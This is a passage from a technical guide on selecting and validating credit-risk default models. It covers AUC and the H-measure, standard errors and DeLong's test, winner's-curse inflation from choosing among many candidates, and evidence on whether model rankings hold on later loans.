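The ranking of candidate models can depend on the performance measure. Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024), in *Selecting a classification performance measure*, applied four methods, including logistic regression and a random forest, to two datasets and ranked them on ten measures. A method's rank could change radically from one measure to the next. Reporting several measures doesn't solve this, since A may beat B and B beat C while C beats A. Developers therefore need to specify the deciding measure in a selection rule before they see any results, so that they can't pick the measure on which their preferred model wins.

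For flexible models, it may be better to tune on a measure that includes calibration. Dening, Kavak and colleagues (2026), in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You*, compared ten methods for predicting when an event will happen, using 49 datasets from medicine, engineering and other fields. They tuned each method separately on a ranking measure, a form of Brier score and a measure of error in predicted time. For tree-based methods and neural networks, tuning on the Brier-type score gave much better calibration than tuning on ranking, and the models ranked almost as well. The study did not test 12-month default models, but developers of boosted trees can easily run the same comparison on their own loans.

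### Hand's objection to the AUC

A bank that uses a score cutoff to approve applicants will approve some people who default and decline some who would have repaid. Let c be the cost of approving a defaulter divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of declining a good borrower. If c is 0.95, approving a defaulter costs 19 times as much as declining a good borrower. For any value of c, some cutoff gives the lowest total cost.

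Banks rarely know c when they choose a model, partly because it depends on future economic conditions. A reasonable response is to work out the lowest cost for many values of c and average them, with more weight on the likelier values. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, proved that the AUC amounts to an average of this kind. If π is the share of borrowers who default, then

average cost = 2 × π × (1 − π) × (1 − AUC)

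The weights depend on how the model's own scores are distributed, so two models get different weights. In Hand's illustration, an analyst who uses the AUC might in effect put an 80 percent probability on one error being nine times as serious as the other when judging a logistic regression, but only 20 percent when judging a tree. The relative cost of a bad loan and a lost customer is a fact about lending and can't depend on the statistical method. Hand likens comparing models by AUC to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then comparing the numbers.

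His alternative, the H-measure, uses the same weights for every model:

H = 1 − L / L_max

L = ∫ min over t of [c × π × A(t) + (1 − c) × (1 − π) × D(t)] × w(c) dc

Here A(t) is the share of defaulters the bank would approve with cutoff t, D(t) is the share of non-defaulters it would decline, and w(c) is the weight on each value of c. L_max is the same average for a model that can't tell the two groups apart. *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance* (Hand and Anagnostopoulos, 2021) explains H as the fraction of that cost that the model removes.

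Hand showed that AUC and H can rank models differently on data from real bank customers. A logistic regression on age, number of children, other dependants and phone ownership had an AUC of 0.567 and an H of 0.038. Another, on home value, mortgage and regular outgoings, had a higher AUC, 0.591, but a lower H, 0.035. Both models were poor and Hand gave no margins of error, so the example doesn't establish which was better.

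The H-measure still needs weights. Hand first proposed the symmetric Beta(2,2) distribution, which peaks where the two errors cost the same. That is an odd assumption for lending, where a default can wipe out the profit from many good loans. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) replaced it with a distribution that depends on the default rate. If 5 percent of borrowers default, the new distribution peaks where approving a defaulter costs 19 times as much as declining a good borrower. The KS statistic implies the same ratio at that default rate, although few of its users would think of it in terms of costs.

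The main reply came from Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*. They accepted Hand's algebra but not his assumption that users always choose the best cutoff for their costs. A cutoff that is best on one sample may not be best on the next. If the cutoff is instead the score of a randomly chosen borrower, and every balance of costs is equally likely, the AUC is directly related to expected loss, and the assumptions about costs are the same for every model. Flach and colleagues also showed that H is a variation on an older measure, the area under the cost curve, and argued that Hand's Beta(2,2) weights were no less arbitrary than equal weights.

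Hand and Anagnostopoulos extended the criticism in their 2013 paper, showing that the inconsistency remains even if an analyst ignores costs and averages the share of borrowers the model classifies correctly. They made one exception, for a bank that will approve a fixed share of applicants whatever their PDs. The AUC is then consistent across models, but it treats every share from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, and most of that range is irrelevant to a lender that always approves between 60 and 80 percent.

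Robustness to noise is also a practical argument for the AUC. *An Empirical Evaluation of Ranking Measures With Respect to Robustness to Noise* (Berrar, 2014) added errors to real and artificial data and found that the AUC was, overall, more robust than KS or the H-measure, though the differences were modest at low levels of noise. Even if the AUC measures slightly the wrong thing, it may therefore sometimes pick the better model more often than a more relevant but less stable measure.

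A bank's best option is probably to compare models using what it knows about its likely cutoffs. Lending managers can usually name the lowest, most likely and highest cutoffs they would consider. In his 2004 paper, Hand proposed weighting the costs with a triangle that peaks at the most likely cutoff and falls to zero at the other two. This weighting matches the decision better than the AUC or the standard H-measure, and developers can still report the AUC for comparison with other models. Neither the AUC nor H as Hand first defined it can detect that every PD is half what it should be, so the bank needs a calibration check in any case.

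### How much an AUC varies by chance

If the bank could draw another set of loans from the same period, each model's AUC would come out slightly different. The standard error describes the typical size of this variation. Hanley and McNeil published a widely used formula for it in 1982. With an AUC of A, n_D defaulters and n_N non-defaulters,

SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (n_D − 1)(Q1 − A²) + (n_N − 1)(Q2 − A²)] / (n_D × n_N)}

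Q1 = A / (2 − A) and Q2 = 2A² / (1 + A)

Q1 estimates the chance that two random defaulters both rank above one random non-defaulter. Q2 estimates the chance that one random defaulter ranks above two random non-defaulters.

With 500 defaults, 9,500 non-defaults and an AUC of 0.75, Q1 is 0.600 and Q2 is 0.643, so the numerator is about 782 and the denominator is 4,750,000. The standard error is 0.0128, and a 95 percent interval for the AUC runs from about 0.725 to 0.775. The standard error of the Gini is twice as large.

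The standard error depends far more on the number of defaults than on the total number of loans. Adding 85,500 non-defaulters lowers it only to 0.0127, while keeping the original 9,500 non-defaulters and adding 1,500 defaulters lowers it to 0.0066. A sample of 100,000 loans can therefore be small for choosing among models if few of the loans defaulted.

### Comparing two models on the same loans

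Suppose a challenger has an AUC of 0.77 and the champion 0.75, each with a standard error of 0.0128. If the bank had tested them on separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be 0.0128 × √2 = 0.018, and a lead of 0.02 could easily be due to chance.

But banks normally score the same loans with both models, and the errors then move together. If the sample happens to contain many defaulters with obvious warning signs, both AUCs rise. With a correlation of r between the errors,

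SE of difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂)

At a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 0.0081, so the same lead is now about 2.5 standard errors. A lead that large would rarely happen by chance if the models were equally good. A test that ignores the pairing can miss a real improvement.

DeLong's test, which Elizabeth DeLong and colleagues published in 1988, estimates the standard error of the difference directly from the loans. It works as follows:

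1. For each defaulter, calculate the share of non-defaulters whom the model ranks below that person. Do this for both models and subtract the champion's figure from the challenger's.
2. For each non-defaulter, calculate the share of defaulters whom the model ranks above that person, and subtract in the same way.
3. Find the variance of the differences among defaulters and divide it by the number of defaulters. Do the same for non-defaulters, and add the two results.
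4. Take the square root to get the standard error, and divide the difference in AUC by it.

In the ten-borrower example, the two models treat borrowers 1 and 2 identically. The champion ranks borrower 5 above five of the seven non-defaulters and the challenger ranks borrower 5 above six, so the differences among defaulters are 0, 0 and 1/7. Among non-defaulters, only borrower 4 has a nonzero difference, which is 1/3. Each group contributes 0.00227 to the variance. The standard error is √0.00454 = 0.067, so the lead of 0.048 gives a z of 0.7. Ten borrowers are far too few for a reliable test, but the calculation is the same for 10,000.

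DeLong's test assumes that the loans are independent. If some customers have several loans, the results for those loans will be related and the standard error will be too small. For KS or a cost-based measure, the bank can use a paired bootstrap instead. It draws loans at random from the sample, with replacement, calculates the measure for both models on that draw, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times to see how much the difference varies. Drawing customers rather than loans also accounts for customers with several loans.

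The test also assumes that both models were fixed in advance, so it cannot account for the other 19 candidates that the developers tried before choosing this one.

### Why the winner's score is too high

If 20 candidate models all have a true AUC of 0.75, some will score above 0.75 on any sample and some below. The developers pick the model with the highest score, so that score is almost certainly too high.

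The expected size of the error depends on how much the candidates' errors differ. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, most of the variation raises or lowers all 20 AUCs together and has no effect on which one wins. The part specific to each candidate has a standard deviation of 0.0128 × √(1 − 0.8) = 0.0057. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so

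expected inflation = 1.87 × 0.0128 × √0.2 = 0.011

| Equally good candidates | Expected inflation of the winner's AUC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.007 |
| 20 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 0.014 |

A development team might report an AUC gain of 0.011 as an achievement. Choosing the best of 20 candidates also distorts the significance test. Suppose the champion is exactly as good as the candidates, and its errors are as correlated with theirs as theirs are with one another. A paired test with a 2.5 percent chance of wrongly declaring a single challenger better would then declare the best of the 20 better about 21 percent of the time.

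Picking the highest scorer can still be sensible. If the candidates differ in quality, the winner is probably better than average, just not by as much as it appears. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for this. Let s be the standard deviation of the candidates' true quality and e the standard deviation of the error specific to each one. The fraction of the winner's lead over the average candidate that is real is, on average,

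s² / (s² + e²)

Suppose a bank compares 20 candidate models whose true performance has a standard deviation of 0.0057, and the error in measuring each model's performance has the same standard deviation. On average, the model that scores best will appear 0.015 better than the average candidate but will really be about 0.0076 better. If the standard deviation of true performance is 0.02 instead, and the measurement error is unchanged, 92 percent of the apparent lead is real. The lead is therefore most exaggerated when developers compare many minor variations on one model, because their true performance differs little.

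Cawley and Talbot set out the general theory in 2010. They showed that choosing between models can overfit the data, just as fitting a model can, because the score used for the choice contains random error. Even an unbiased score can lead to overfitting if it varies a lot from sample to sample. In their experiments, the effect was often as large as the differences between competing methods, so a method could appear to be the best in a paper because of how the author had tuned it.

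Recent evidence comes mostly from outside banking. Karim (2026), in *Does a Developed Comorbidity Index Really Add Value?*, simulated researchers who build several medical risk scores, keep the best and compare it with a standard score. The simulated researchers corrected for overfitting in the best score, but not for having chosen it from several candidates. With one candidate, their 95 percent intervals contained the true difference 94 percent of the time. With 100 candidates, coverage fell to 70 percent. When there was no true improvement, they claimed one about 30 percent of the time, instead of the intended 2.5 percent.

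Karim also found that a larger sample makes false claims of improvement smaller but no less frequent. With four times as many defaults and non-defaults, the inflation in the 20-candidate example falls from 0.011 to about 0.005, but the standard error of the difference also halves. A large bank may therefore switch models because of a tiny, statistically significant gain that isn't real.

### Tuning and repeated use of one holdout

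Every combination of settings that developers try is a candidate. If they test boosted trees with five depths, four learning rates and five numbers of trees, they have 100 candidates. Neighbouring settings produce very similar models, which limits how much choosing the best one inflates its score. With a correlation of 0.98 between their errors, the best score among 100 equally good versions is inflated by about 0.0045. But if the developers then compare that score with the score of a single untuned logistic regression, the inflation gives the trees an unfair advantage.

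Many candidate models never appear in the final report. In his 2004 paper, Hand counts choosing variables and splitting them into categories as part of building a scorecard, along with estimating the weights. A developer who tried six ways of grouping income and kept the best chose among six candidates, even if the documentation describes only one model.

A holdout sample protects against this only while the developers don't use it to make modeling decisions. Suppose they fit a model to the 42,000 development loans at the invented bank, check it on the 18,000 in the holdout, and find an AUC of 0.742. They drop two variables and get 0.745, then regroup the values of a third and get 0.749. The holdout's defaults have influenced each decision, even though no model was fitted to them, and after 50 rounds the holdout has become part of the development data. The same thing can happen over several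 years if the bank tests each new challenger on the same holdout and keeps only those that do well.

Hu and Tang measured how much repeated selection on the same data inflates scores in language models that rewrite their own instructions. A program kept a rewrite only if it did better on a small set of test questions, which stayed the same in every round. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on questions not used for selection. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Banks have many more loans than this and their candidate models usually differ less, so these figures shouldn't be applied to AUCs. The results show that the error can build up even when each decision looks reasonable, and that it shrinks as the selection set grows.

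### Remedies and their costs

The simplest protection is a final sample that nobody uses until the developers have chosen a model and fixed its settings. They then score that sample once and report the result, even if it is disappointing.

This removes the average inflation but makes both stages less precise. If the bank splits 500 defaults and 9,500 non-defaults equally between selection and final testing, the standard error of each AUC rises from 0.0128 to 0.018. Similarly, Hu and Tang found that using 64 fresh questions removed the average bias but left individual estimates off by about 6 points.

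Nested cross-validation makes fuller use of scarce defaults. In ordinary five-fold cross-validation, the developers divide the loans into five parts, fit a model to four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has served as the test. In the nested version, they set aside one part, use cross-validation on the other four to choose the best candidate, fit it to those four, and test it on the part they set aside. They repeat this for each part, so no loan helps choose the model that is tested on it.

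Nested cross-validation with 100 settings and five folds at both levels requires 2,500 model fits, plus five to refit the winners. This is quick for logistic regression but can be slow for large boosted-tree models. Each of the five outer rounds may choose a different winner, so the average score measures how well the selection process works, not how good the production model is. Confidence intervals also require care. In Karim's comparison, applying DeLong's method to pooled cross-validation results gave intervals that were too narrow.

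Karim's own remedy is to repeat the selection within a bootstrap. For each random draw of the data, the analyst refits all the candidates, picks the best again and measures how much its score is inflated. This kept the intervals' coverage near 92 percent, however many candidates there were. The method evaluates the model actually chosen, which is usually what a bank wants, but it requires 10,000 fits for 20 candidates and 500 draws.

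A bank can also correct the significance test for the number of candidates. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by that number, so with 20 candidates a 2.5 percent test becomes a 0.125 percent test. With a standard error of 0.0081, a challenger then needs a lead of about 0.024 instead of 0.016. The bank will therefore miss more real improvements. If one challenger is truly 0.02 better, the ordinary test detects it 69 percent of the time and the corrected test only 29 percent. The correction is also stricter than necessary when candidates are very similar, because 20 near-copies are less likely to produce a large lead by chance than 20 distinct models.

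A minimum margin, such as requiring the challenger to win by 0.015 AUC, is easier to explain to managers. Hu and Tang's model suggests a way to set the margin for a single challenger. Suppose past challengers were on average 0.005 worse than the champion, and the standard error of the measured difference is 0.0081. If the challengers' true quality had a standard deviation of 0.01, a challenger with a measured lead above 0.0033 is probably better than the champion. If the standard deviation was only 0.004, the lead has to exceed 0.021, because most challengers that appear to win are lucky. Few banks have records of enough challengers to estimate these figures well, but even rough estimates are a better basis for the margin than an arbitrary round number.

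Under the one-standard-error rule, which Breiman and colleagues popularized in 1984 for decision trees, developers choose the simplest candidate whose score is within one standard error of the best. The choice can depend on which standard error they use. Suppose boosted trees have an AUC of 0.761 and a scorecard has 0.752. The gap of 0.009 is less than the standard error of a single AUC, 0.0128, so the bank would keep the scorecard. But the gap is more than the paired standard error, 0.0081, so if the bank used that instead, it would choose the trees. The rule gives up some accuracy for a model that is easier to explain and check, which may be worthwhile in lending. It doesn't correct any bias that selection adds to the winner's reported score.

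Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to reuse a holdout in 2015. Software holds the data, and developers query it to test their models. If a model's results on the fitting data and the holdout are close, the software reports only the fitting result. If they differ by more than a set amount, it reports the holdout result with random noise added. Developers learn less about the holdout from each query, so the holdout stays useful for longer. But the reported results are less exact, the software must eventually stop providing them, and the method fails if someone can open the holdout file directly.

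These methods are better at correcting the reported score than at finding a better model. Hu and Tang tried several stricter rules for accepting a rewrite, including a second test on separate questions, and none reliably did better than keeping whichever version scored higher. A bank with 20 similar candidates may end up with the same challenger whichever method it uses, but a corrected score will keep it from expecting a gain of 0.02 and getting 0.009.

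A sensible approach for most banks is to keep the list of candidates short, record every one, choose between them by cross-validation and save one sample for a final test. The invented bank can use its 15,000 loans from early 2024, which are also more recent than the development data. If 4 percent of those borrowers default, an AUC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.012. If the sampling errors of the two models' AUCs have a correlation of 0.8, the challenger's lead over the champion would have to exceed about 0.014 to be distinguishable from chance.

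## Whether the winner on development data stays ahead on later loans

Credit-risk models usually rank later borrowers less well than those in the development sample. This decline affects the choice between two models only if it changes which one ranks borrowers better. If the champion's AUC falls from 0.75 to 0.72 and the challenger's from 0.77 to 0.74, the challenger is still the better choice. If the challenger's AUC falls to 0.71 instead, the bank should have kept the champion.

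One position is that the models' ranking rarely changes on later loans. Missed payments and heavy card use are signs of risk in almost any year, and rival models built from the same data depend on much the same signs. When those signs become less informative, every model gets worse by a similar amount. On this view, a bank can choose a model from its development results and use later loans mainly to correct the level of the PDs.

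The opposing position is that change harms some models much more than others. Borrowers change when a bank enters a new market, lending policy changes when the bank wants to grow, and a recession can cause defaults among people who looked safe. A model that depends on patterns peculiar to the development period will then lose more accuracy than the others, and those patterns may be why it did best on the development data.

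### Bank-specific and system-wide models in Brazil

In *Forecasting Out-of-Time Credit Scoring Model Risk*, a working paper published by Brazil's central bank, Yoshida, Schiozer and colleagues (2026) counted how often the model that did best on development data was still ahead a year later. They studied a choice between data sources rather than methods. A bank can build a model from its own loans, which most closely resemble its future loans, or from the loans of the whole financial system, which are far more numerous and varied.

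The data cover loans to very small and small businesses from 2014 to 2017, about 200,000 a month, from 425 institutions. For every March and September, the researchers fitted one system-wide model and six bank-specific ones, one for each of the five largest lenders and one for all the other institutions, treated as a single bank. Every model was a LASSO regression, which shrinks the weights on its variables and drops the least useful ones. The models drew on 114 variables about the loan, the borrower's credit history and the firm. Default meant being at least 90 days overdue.

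Six banks and eight dates gave 48 comparisons. The researchers judged each model by the correlation between its predictions and actual outcomes, coded as 1 for a default and 0 otherwise. The bank-specific model won 46 of the 48 comparisons in-sample and 42 in an out-of-sample test on other loans from the same date.

Twelve months later, that advantage had largely gone. The in-sample winner was the better model in only 26 of the 48 comparisons (54.2 percent), barely better than chance. The out-of-sample winner was the better model in 30 (62.5 percent). Near-ties do not explain the poor result, because the in-sample winner was still better in only 24 of 44 comparisons after the researchers left out four in which the later difference was not statistically significant.

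The results varied greatly by bank. The bank-specific model was ahead a year later on all eight dates at Bank E and on seven at Bank B. The system-wide model was ahead on seven dates at Bank C and on six at Bank D. Two of Bank C's own models had overfitted badly, with correlations more than 40 percent lower out-of-sample than in-sample. In those cases a holdout from the same period clearly showed the overfitting without a year's wait.

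### Forecasting the later winner before the defaults arrive

A bank choosing a model often has data on its newest borrowers but does not yet know which of them will default. Yoshida and colleagues tested several ways to use these data.

The first check was the population stability index (PSI), which measures how far the distribution of a model's predictions has moved since development. Ruling out any model with a PSI above 0.25 raised the number of correct in-sample choices from 26 to 27, and a stricter limit of 0.10 raised it to 28. The index flagged Bank C's two overfitted models, but also a Bank E model that went on to beat its system-wide rival. A large shift in predictions is therefore a reason to investigate a model but not proof that it will perform worse.

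| Selection rule | Later winner found, out of 48 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Higher in-sample correlation | 26 | 54.2% |
| Same, excluding models with PSI above 0.25 | 27 | 56.3% |
| Same, excluding models with PSI above 0.10 | 28 | 58.3% |
| Higher out-of-sample correlation | 30 | 62.5% |
| Same, excluding models with PSI above 0.10 | 30 | 62.5% |
| Similar shrinkage | 26 | 54.2% |
| Bayesian estimate | 32 | 66.7% |
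| Monte Carlo simulation | 34 | 70.8% |

The shrinkage method starts from the out-of-sample test, where the researchers regress actual defaults on the model's predictions. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, a sign of overfitting. The researchers then multiply each model's slope by the standard deviation of its predictions on the later loans and choose the model with the higher product. The method assumes the slope will be the same a year later, but it changed.

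The Bayesian method sorts a model's predictions into bands and assumes that each band will keep its old default rate. The researchers then count how many later loans fall into each band and estimate how much higher the model's predictions will be for defaulters than for borrowers in general.

The Monte Carlo method, which did best, invents the missing outcomes:

1. Score each later loan with both models and average the two predictions.
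2. Draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each loan, and count the loan as a default if the number is below the average prediction.
3. Calculate the correlation between these simulated defaults and each model's predictions.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times, find the median difference between the two correlations, and choose the model it favours.

A little algebra shows what this method rewards. Let s_A and s_B be the standard deviations of the two models' predictions, r the correlation between those predictions, and s_Y the standard deviation of the simulated outcomes. In a large portfolio,

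correlation for model A ≈ (s_A + r × s_B) / (2 × s_Y)

correlation for model B ≈ (s_B + r × s_A) / (2 × s_Y)

The model with more widely spread predictions therefore wins. Suppose 5 percent of borrowers default, s_A is 0.08, s_B is 0.06 and r is 0.9. The correlations are 0.307 and 0.303, so the method picks model A. Model A is a sensible guess if both models are well calibrated, because a calibrated model gives very different PDs only to borrowers whose actual risks differ. But overfitting also spreads predictions out, and simulated defaults drawn from the models' own predictions can't show whether the wider spread comes from real differences in risk or from overfitting.

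The formulas assume that the average predictions are valid probabilities, but the study's regression equations are linear, so some predictions could be below 0 or above 1. This may be why the simulation could still detect the worst overfitting. In three comparisons, two of them at Bank C, the system-wide model did better even when the researchers simulated defaults from the bank-specific model's predictions alone. With valid probabilities, that should not happen in a large portfolio.

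The methods also differed in how far the chosen model fell behind when the choice was wrong. When the Monte Carlo method chose wrongly, the chosen model's later correlation was on average 0.0160 lower than its rival's. The Bayesian method made two more mistakes, but its average gap was smaller, at 0.0119. The average gap was 0.0225 for the shrinkage method. Adding the stricter PSI limit to the out-of-sample rule gave 30 correct choices and an average gap of 0.0137 on the other 18.

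Forty-eight comparisons are too few to rank these methods with confidence. If the comparisons were independent, a method that guessed at random would get at least 30 right about 6 percent of the time, and at least 34 right well under 1 percent of the time. But they are not independent, because the same system-wide model appears in six of them on each date and the same banks recur throughout. The evidence that the Monte Carlo method is better than an ordinary out-of-sample test is weaker still. It got four more comparisons right, and even if those were the only four on which the two methods differed, it would win all four by chance one time in 16.

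A bank's own history may be more useful than any of these methods. With hindsight, always using the type of model that won more often at each bank would have been right 37 times. The researchers got 38 by picking the best selection rule for each bank after seeing the results. Neither figure is a fair forecast, but both suggest that the same type of model tends to keep winning at the same bank. A bank can check this if it records how its past challengers did on later loans.

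The study used only LASSO regressions, so it can't show whether boosted trees and scorecards would change places as often. Correlation is also an unusual measure for choosing a credit model. It misses errors in the overall level of the PDs, as the AUC does, but unlike the AUC it depends on how far apart the predictions are, so two models that rank borrowers identically can have different correlations.

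### Lenders whose rankings held, and one whose ranking did not

*A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* describes a case in which the models' ranking held on later data. The researchers built three models using data on 129,789 retail borrowers of Nykredit, a Danish lender, observed between August 2017 and December 2019. They then applied the models unchanged to 177,338 Nykredit retail borrowers from January 2021 to December 2024.

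The simplest model was a logistic regression on three summaries of each borrower's accounts. XGBoost, a widely used form of gradient-boosted trees, used 50 such summaries. The third model, a functional logistic regression, treated the daily account record as a continuous curve, so it could detect a borrower whose salary mostly leaves the account on the first banking day of the month, a pattern that monthly averages hide.

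| Model | AUC, out-of-sample | AUC, out-of-time | Brier score, out-of-sample | Brier score, out-of-time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional logistic regression | 0.8996 | 0.8901 | 0.007564 | 0.006186 |
| XGBoost | 0.8940 | 0.8852 | 0.007641 | 0.006146 |
| Logistic regression | 0.8902 | 0.8823 | 0.007684 | 0.006278 |

Each model's AUC fell by between 0.008 and 0.010 on the later loans, and the order stayed the same. The functional model's lead over the ordinary logistic regression was statistically significant in both periods. Its lead over XGBoost was not significant in either, so the study doesn't establish which of those two ranks borrowers better. On the Brier score, where lower is better, the functional model was ahead of XGBoost on the development data but slightly behind it on the later loans. The study compared only three models at one lender, where the lead author works.

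*PDx* reports results from three sets of loans. On personal loans from LendingClub, a random forest, which averages many decision trees, had an AUC of 0.769 on the loans used to fit it, against 0.701 for logistic regression. On other loans from the same period, the two were almost equal, at 0.701 and 0.702, and on later loans the forest was behind, at 0.678 against 0.682. The forest lost nearly all of its lead on loans from the same period because it had overfitted, which an ordinary holdout was enough to reveal.

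On loans backed by the US Small Business Administration, the model that did best out of sample also did best on later loans. XGBoost had an out-of-sample AUC of 0.924, compared with 0.879 for the random forest and less than 0.80 for the other two models. All four kept the same order in the out-of-time test. Without any retraining, XGBoost's AUC then stayed 0.05 to 0.11 above the random forest's in each of the next 12 quarters.

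Loans for two-wheeled vehicles in India gave a different result. Default here meant falling 30 days behind on payments within three months. The last column of the table shows the original models' monthly AUCs, averaged over the following year.

| Model | AUC, out-of-sample | AUC, out-of-time | Average AUC over the next 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.731 | 0.681 | 0.604 |
| Random forest | 0.725 | 0.687 | 0.621 |
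| Logistic regression | 0.700 | 0.664 | 0.585 |
| XGBoost | 0.684 | 0.650 | 0.606 |

The neural network had the highest out-of-sample score, by 0.006, but scored 0.006 below the random forest out-of-time. With about 2,200 defaults in the out-of-time sample and a correlation of 0.8 between the models' errors, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.004, so either result could be due to chance. But the forest then outperformed the neural network in each of the next 12 months, so the out-of-time test had correctly indicated the better model. XGBoost came last in both tests but had the second-highest average over the year.

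A random split can also favour the wrong method outside lending. Rubachev and colleagues compared methods on eight industrial datasets in *TabReD* (2024) and found that the ranking changed when they split the data by date instead of at random.

### Models that won in a boom and lost in the crisis

The clearest reversals come from US mortgages. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (Tan, 2026) used public records from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. After 12 months of each loan, the models predicted whether it would fall 90 days behind in the next 24 months. Among Fannie Mae loans, the default rate was 1.3 percent for those made in 2004, 9.8 percent for 2007 and 0.4 percent for 2010.

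Tan tested each design in two ways. In the first, Tan split loans from 2004 to 2010 at random, so the fitting data already included the crisis. In the second, Tan fitted the models to loans made through 2005 and tested them on loans from 2007 to 2009. The base model combined facts known at the start of the loan, such as the credit score, with six summaries of its payment record.

One possible improvement added unemployment and house prices as ordinary inputs. Another used a recurrent model, which processes the payment record month by month and keeps a running score. Tan let either economic conditions or the calendar date determine how much weight that score gave to past problems.

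| Addition to the Fannie Mae base model | Change in AUC, random split | Change in AUC, crisis loans |
|---|---|---|
| Economic data as ordinary inputs | +0.017 | −0.002 |
| Recurrent scores adjusted by calendar date | +0.013 to +0.015 | −0.046 to −0.021 |
| Recurrent scores adjusted by economic conditions | +0.014 | +0.015 to +0.021 |

The additions performed about equally well on the random split, where the first would have won narrowly. Only the last helped on the crisis loans. A random split puts loans from every year in both the fitting and test data, so a model can learn from the date, or from an economic figure that stands in for it, that 2007 was a bad year. That doesn't help it predict a year missing from the fitting data. Tan chose the calendar comparison after seeing earlier results, but set out most of the main tests in advance.

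The study also includes a selection rule that worked on one company's loans and failed on the other's. The rule was meant to determine whether the economically adjusted scores could replace the six payment summaries instead of adding to them. On Fannie Mae loans, the replacement did better in both tests for all three random starting points that Tan had held back for confirmation. On Freddie Mac loans, it did better on the random split from all five starting points, by 0.008 to 0.009. On the crisis loans, the difference ranged from −0.027 to +0.007, and the replacement was clearly better from one starting point and clearly worse from another, with no clear difference from the other three.

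Both companies' borrowers went through the same crisis, so a successful test at one lender does not guarantee the same result at another. Adding the new scores to the old ones is safer than replacing them, and it raised the AUC on Freddie Mac's crisis loans by 0.006 to 0.013 from every starting point.

The pandemic had a much smaller effect on the comparison. Tan fitted models to loans from 2015 and 2016 and tested them on loans from 2020 and 2021. Unemployment reached 14.8 percent, but government relief let many borrowers postpone payments, and default rates stayed near 1 percent. Adding the new scores raised the AUC for Fannie Mae by only 0.004 to 0.005, and the result for Freddie Mac was inconclusive. An economic shock may do little to separate the performance of two models unless it leads to many more recorded defaults.

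### Why predicted default rates fail sooner than rankings

*Development and Validation of Credit Scoring Models* (2008), by Dennis Glennon of the OCC and colleagues, tested scorecards on borrowers from the development period and from later periods. The data came from a large OCC database of US credit-card borrowers. Carefully built scorecards continued to rank borrowers well in the near future, but the same methods were likely to fail to predict actual default rates. The OCC's 1997 example of a scorecard that still ranked borrowers but understated their risk fits this pattern.

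This is partly because any general rise in risk makes the PDs too low, while the ranking gets worse only if the rise is greater for some borrowers than for others. The first position is therefore much stronger for a bank choosing whom to approve than for one setting reserves.

Lenders can also change what a model's inputs mean. Rajan, Seru and Vig studied US subprime mortgages from 1997 to 2006 in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (2015). As lenders sold more of their loans to investors, they had less reason to consider facts that investors would never see, such as how secure a borrower's job was. Borrowers with the same reported credit score and down payment became riskier in other ways. A default model fitted to the early years, when lenders sold fewer loans, underestimated later defaults. The errors were largest for borrowers whose unreported circumstances mattered most.

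This could also change which model ranks first, since a model that relies heavily on the reported figures would lose more accuracy than one with its own evidence on income. Rajan, Seru and Vig did not compare such models, but their results show why a bank should check for changes in its lending policy as well as in its score distribution. Borrowers can become riskier while their reported figures look the same as before.

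Models of total losses have a further problem, because they depend on how defaults respond to the economy and most lenders have data on few recessions. In *Quantifying Model Selection Risk* (2021), Breeden and Dobrinov examined construction loans, mortgages and commercial property loans at a US lender with about $20 billion in assets. They tried hundreds of combinations of economic variables for each type of loan. They kept the combinations that were statistically significant, made business sense and predicted higher losses in a severe downturn, then ranked them by fit.

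The best models fitted the past about equally well but made very different forecasts. Under an ordinary economic scenario, forecasts from the 30 models ranked below the chosen ones ranged from −6.7 to −5.5 in log-odds, or quarterly default rates of about 0.12 to 0.41 percent. A bank's choice among these models could more than triple the number of defaults it forecast.

The models' forecasts were closer together for a severe recession. Median estimates of lifetime default differed by 8 to 15 percent in the severe scenario and by 30 to 39 percent in the ordinary one. This may be because all the models were fitted to the same recession, the only one in the data. The similarity of their forecasts is therefore poor evidence that the next recession will follow the same course. Breeden and Dobrinov compared forecasts with each other, not with later defaults, so their study shows how much the choice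 of model changes the forecast but not which model was right.

### What separates the cases

The size of a lead matters most relative to how much leads usually change over time. At Nykredit, the functional model's advantage over logistic regression changed by less than 0.002 between the two periods. On the Indian vehicle loans, the difference between the neural network and the random forest changed by 0.012, enough to reverse it. In the mortgage study, the benefit of adding economic data as ordinary inputs changed by 0.019. XGBoost's lead of 0.045 on small-business loans was larger than any of these changes.

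A bank with records of earlier comparisons can roughly estimate the probability that a challenger will stay ahead. Suppose the change in the gap between two of its models from one period to the next has a standard deviation of 0.01, and the gap is as likely to widen as to narrow. A challenger that is 0.005 ahead has a 69 percent chance of staying ahead. The chance is 84 percent with a lead of 0.01 and 98 percent with a lead of 0.02. These figures are too high if the bank picked the challenger from many candidates, because part of its measured lead will be luck.

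The type of method is a poor predictor of how much performance a model will lose on later loans, although flexible models can lose more. XGBoost kept its lead for 12 quarters on small-business loans but came last in both tests on vehicle loans. In Brazil, the same regression method produced both stable and badly overfitted models, depending on whose loans were used to fit them. A large drop in performance from in-sample to out-of-sample data is a better warning sign, and the bank can measure it before any later loans are available.

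The kind of change matters too. If a bank makes more loans of a type that was already common in the development sample, a model that predicted those loans well should continue to do so. Conditions outside the range of the development data are more dangerous, particularly for trees. A tree fitted when unemployment was between 4.4 and 5.6 percent, as it was for the mortgages made up to 2005, has no basis for treating 10 percent differently from 5.6 percent. A change in how the bank or its brokers select borrowers can be harder to detect, because every input may stay within its usual range.

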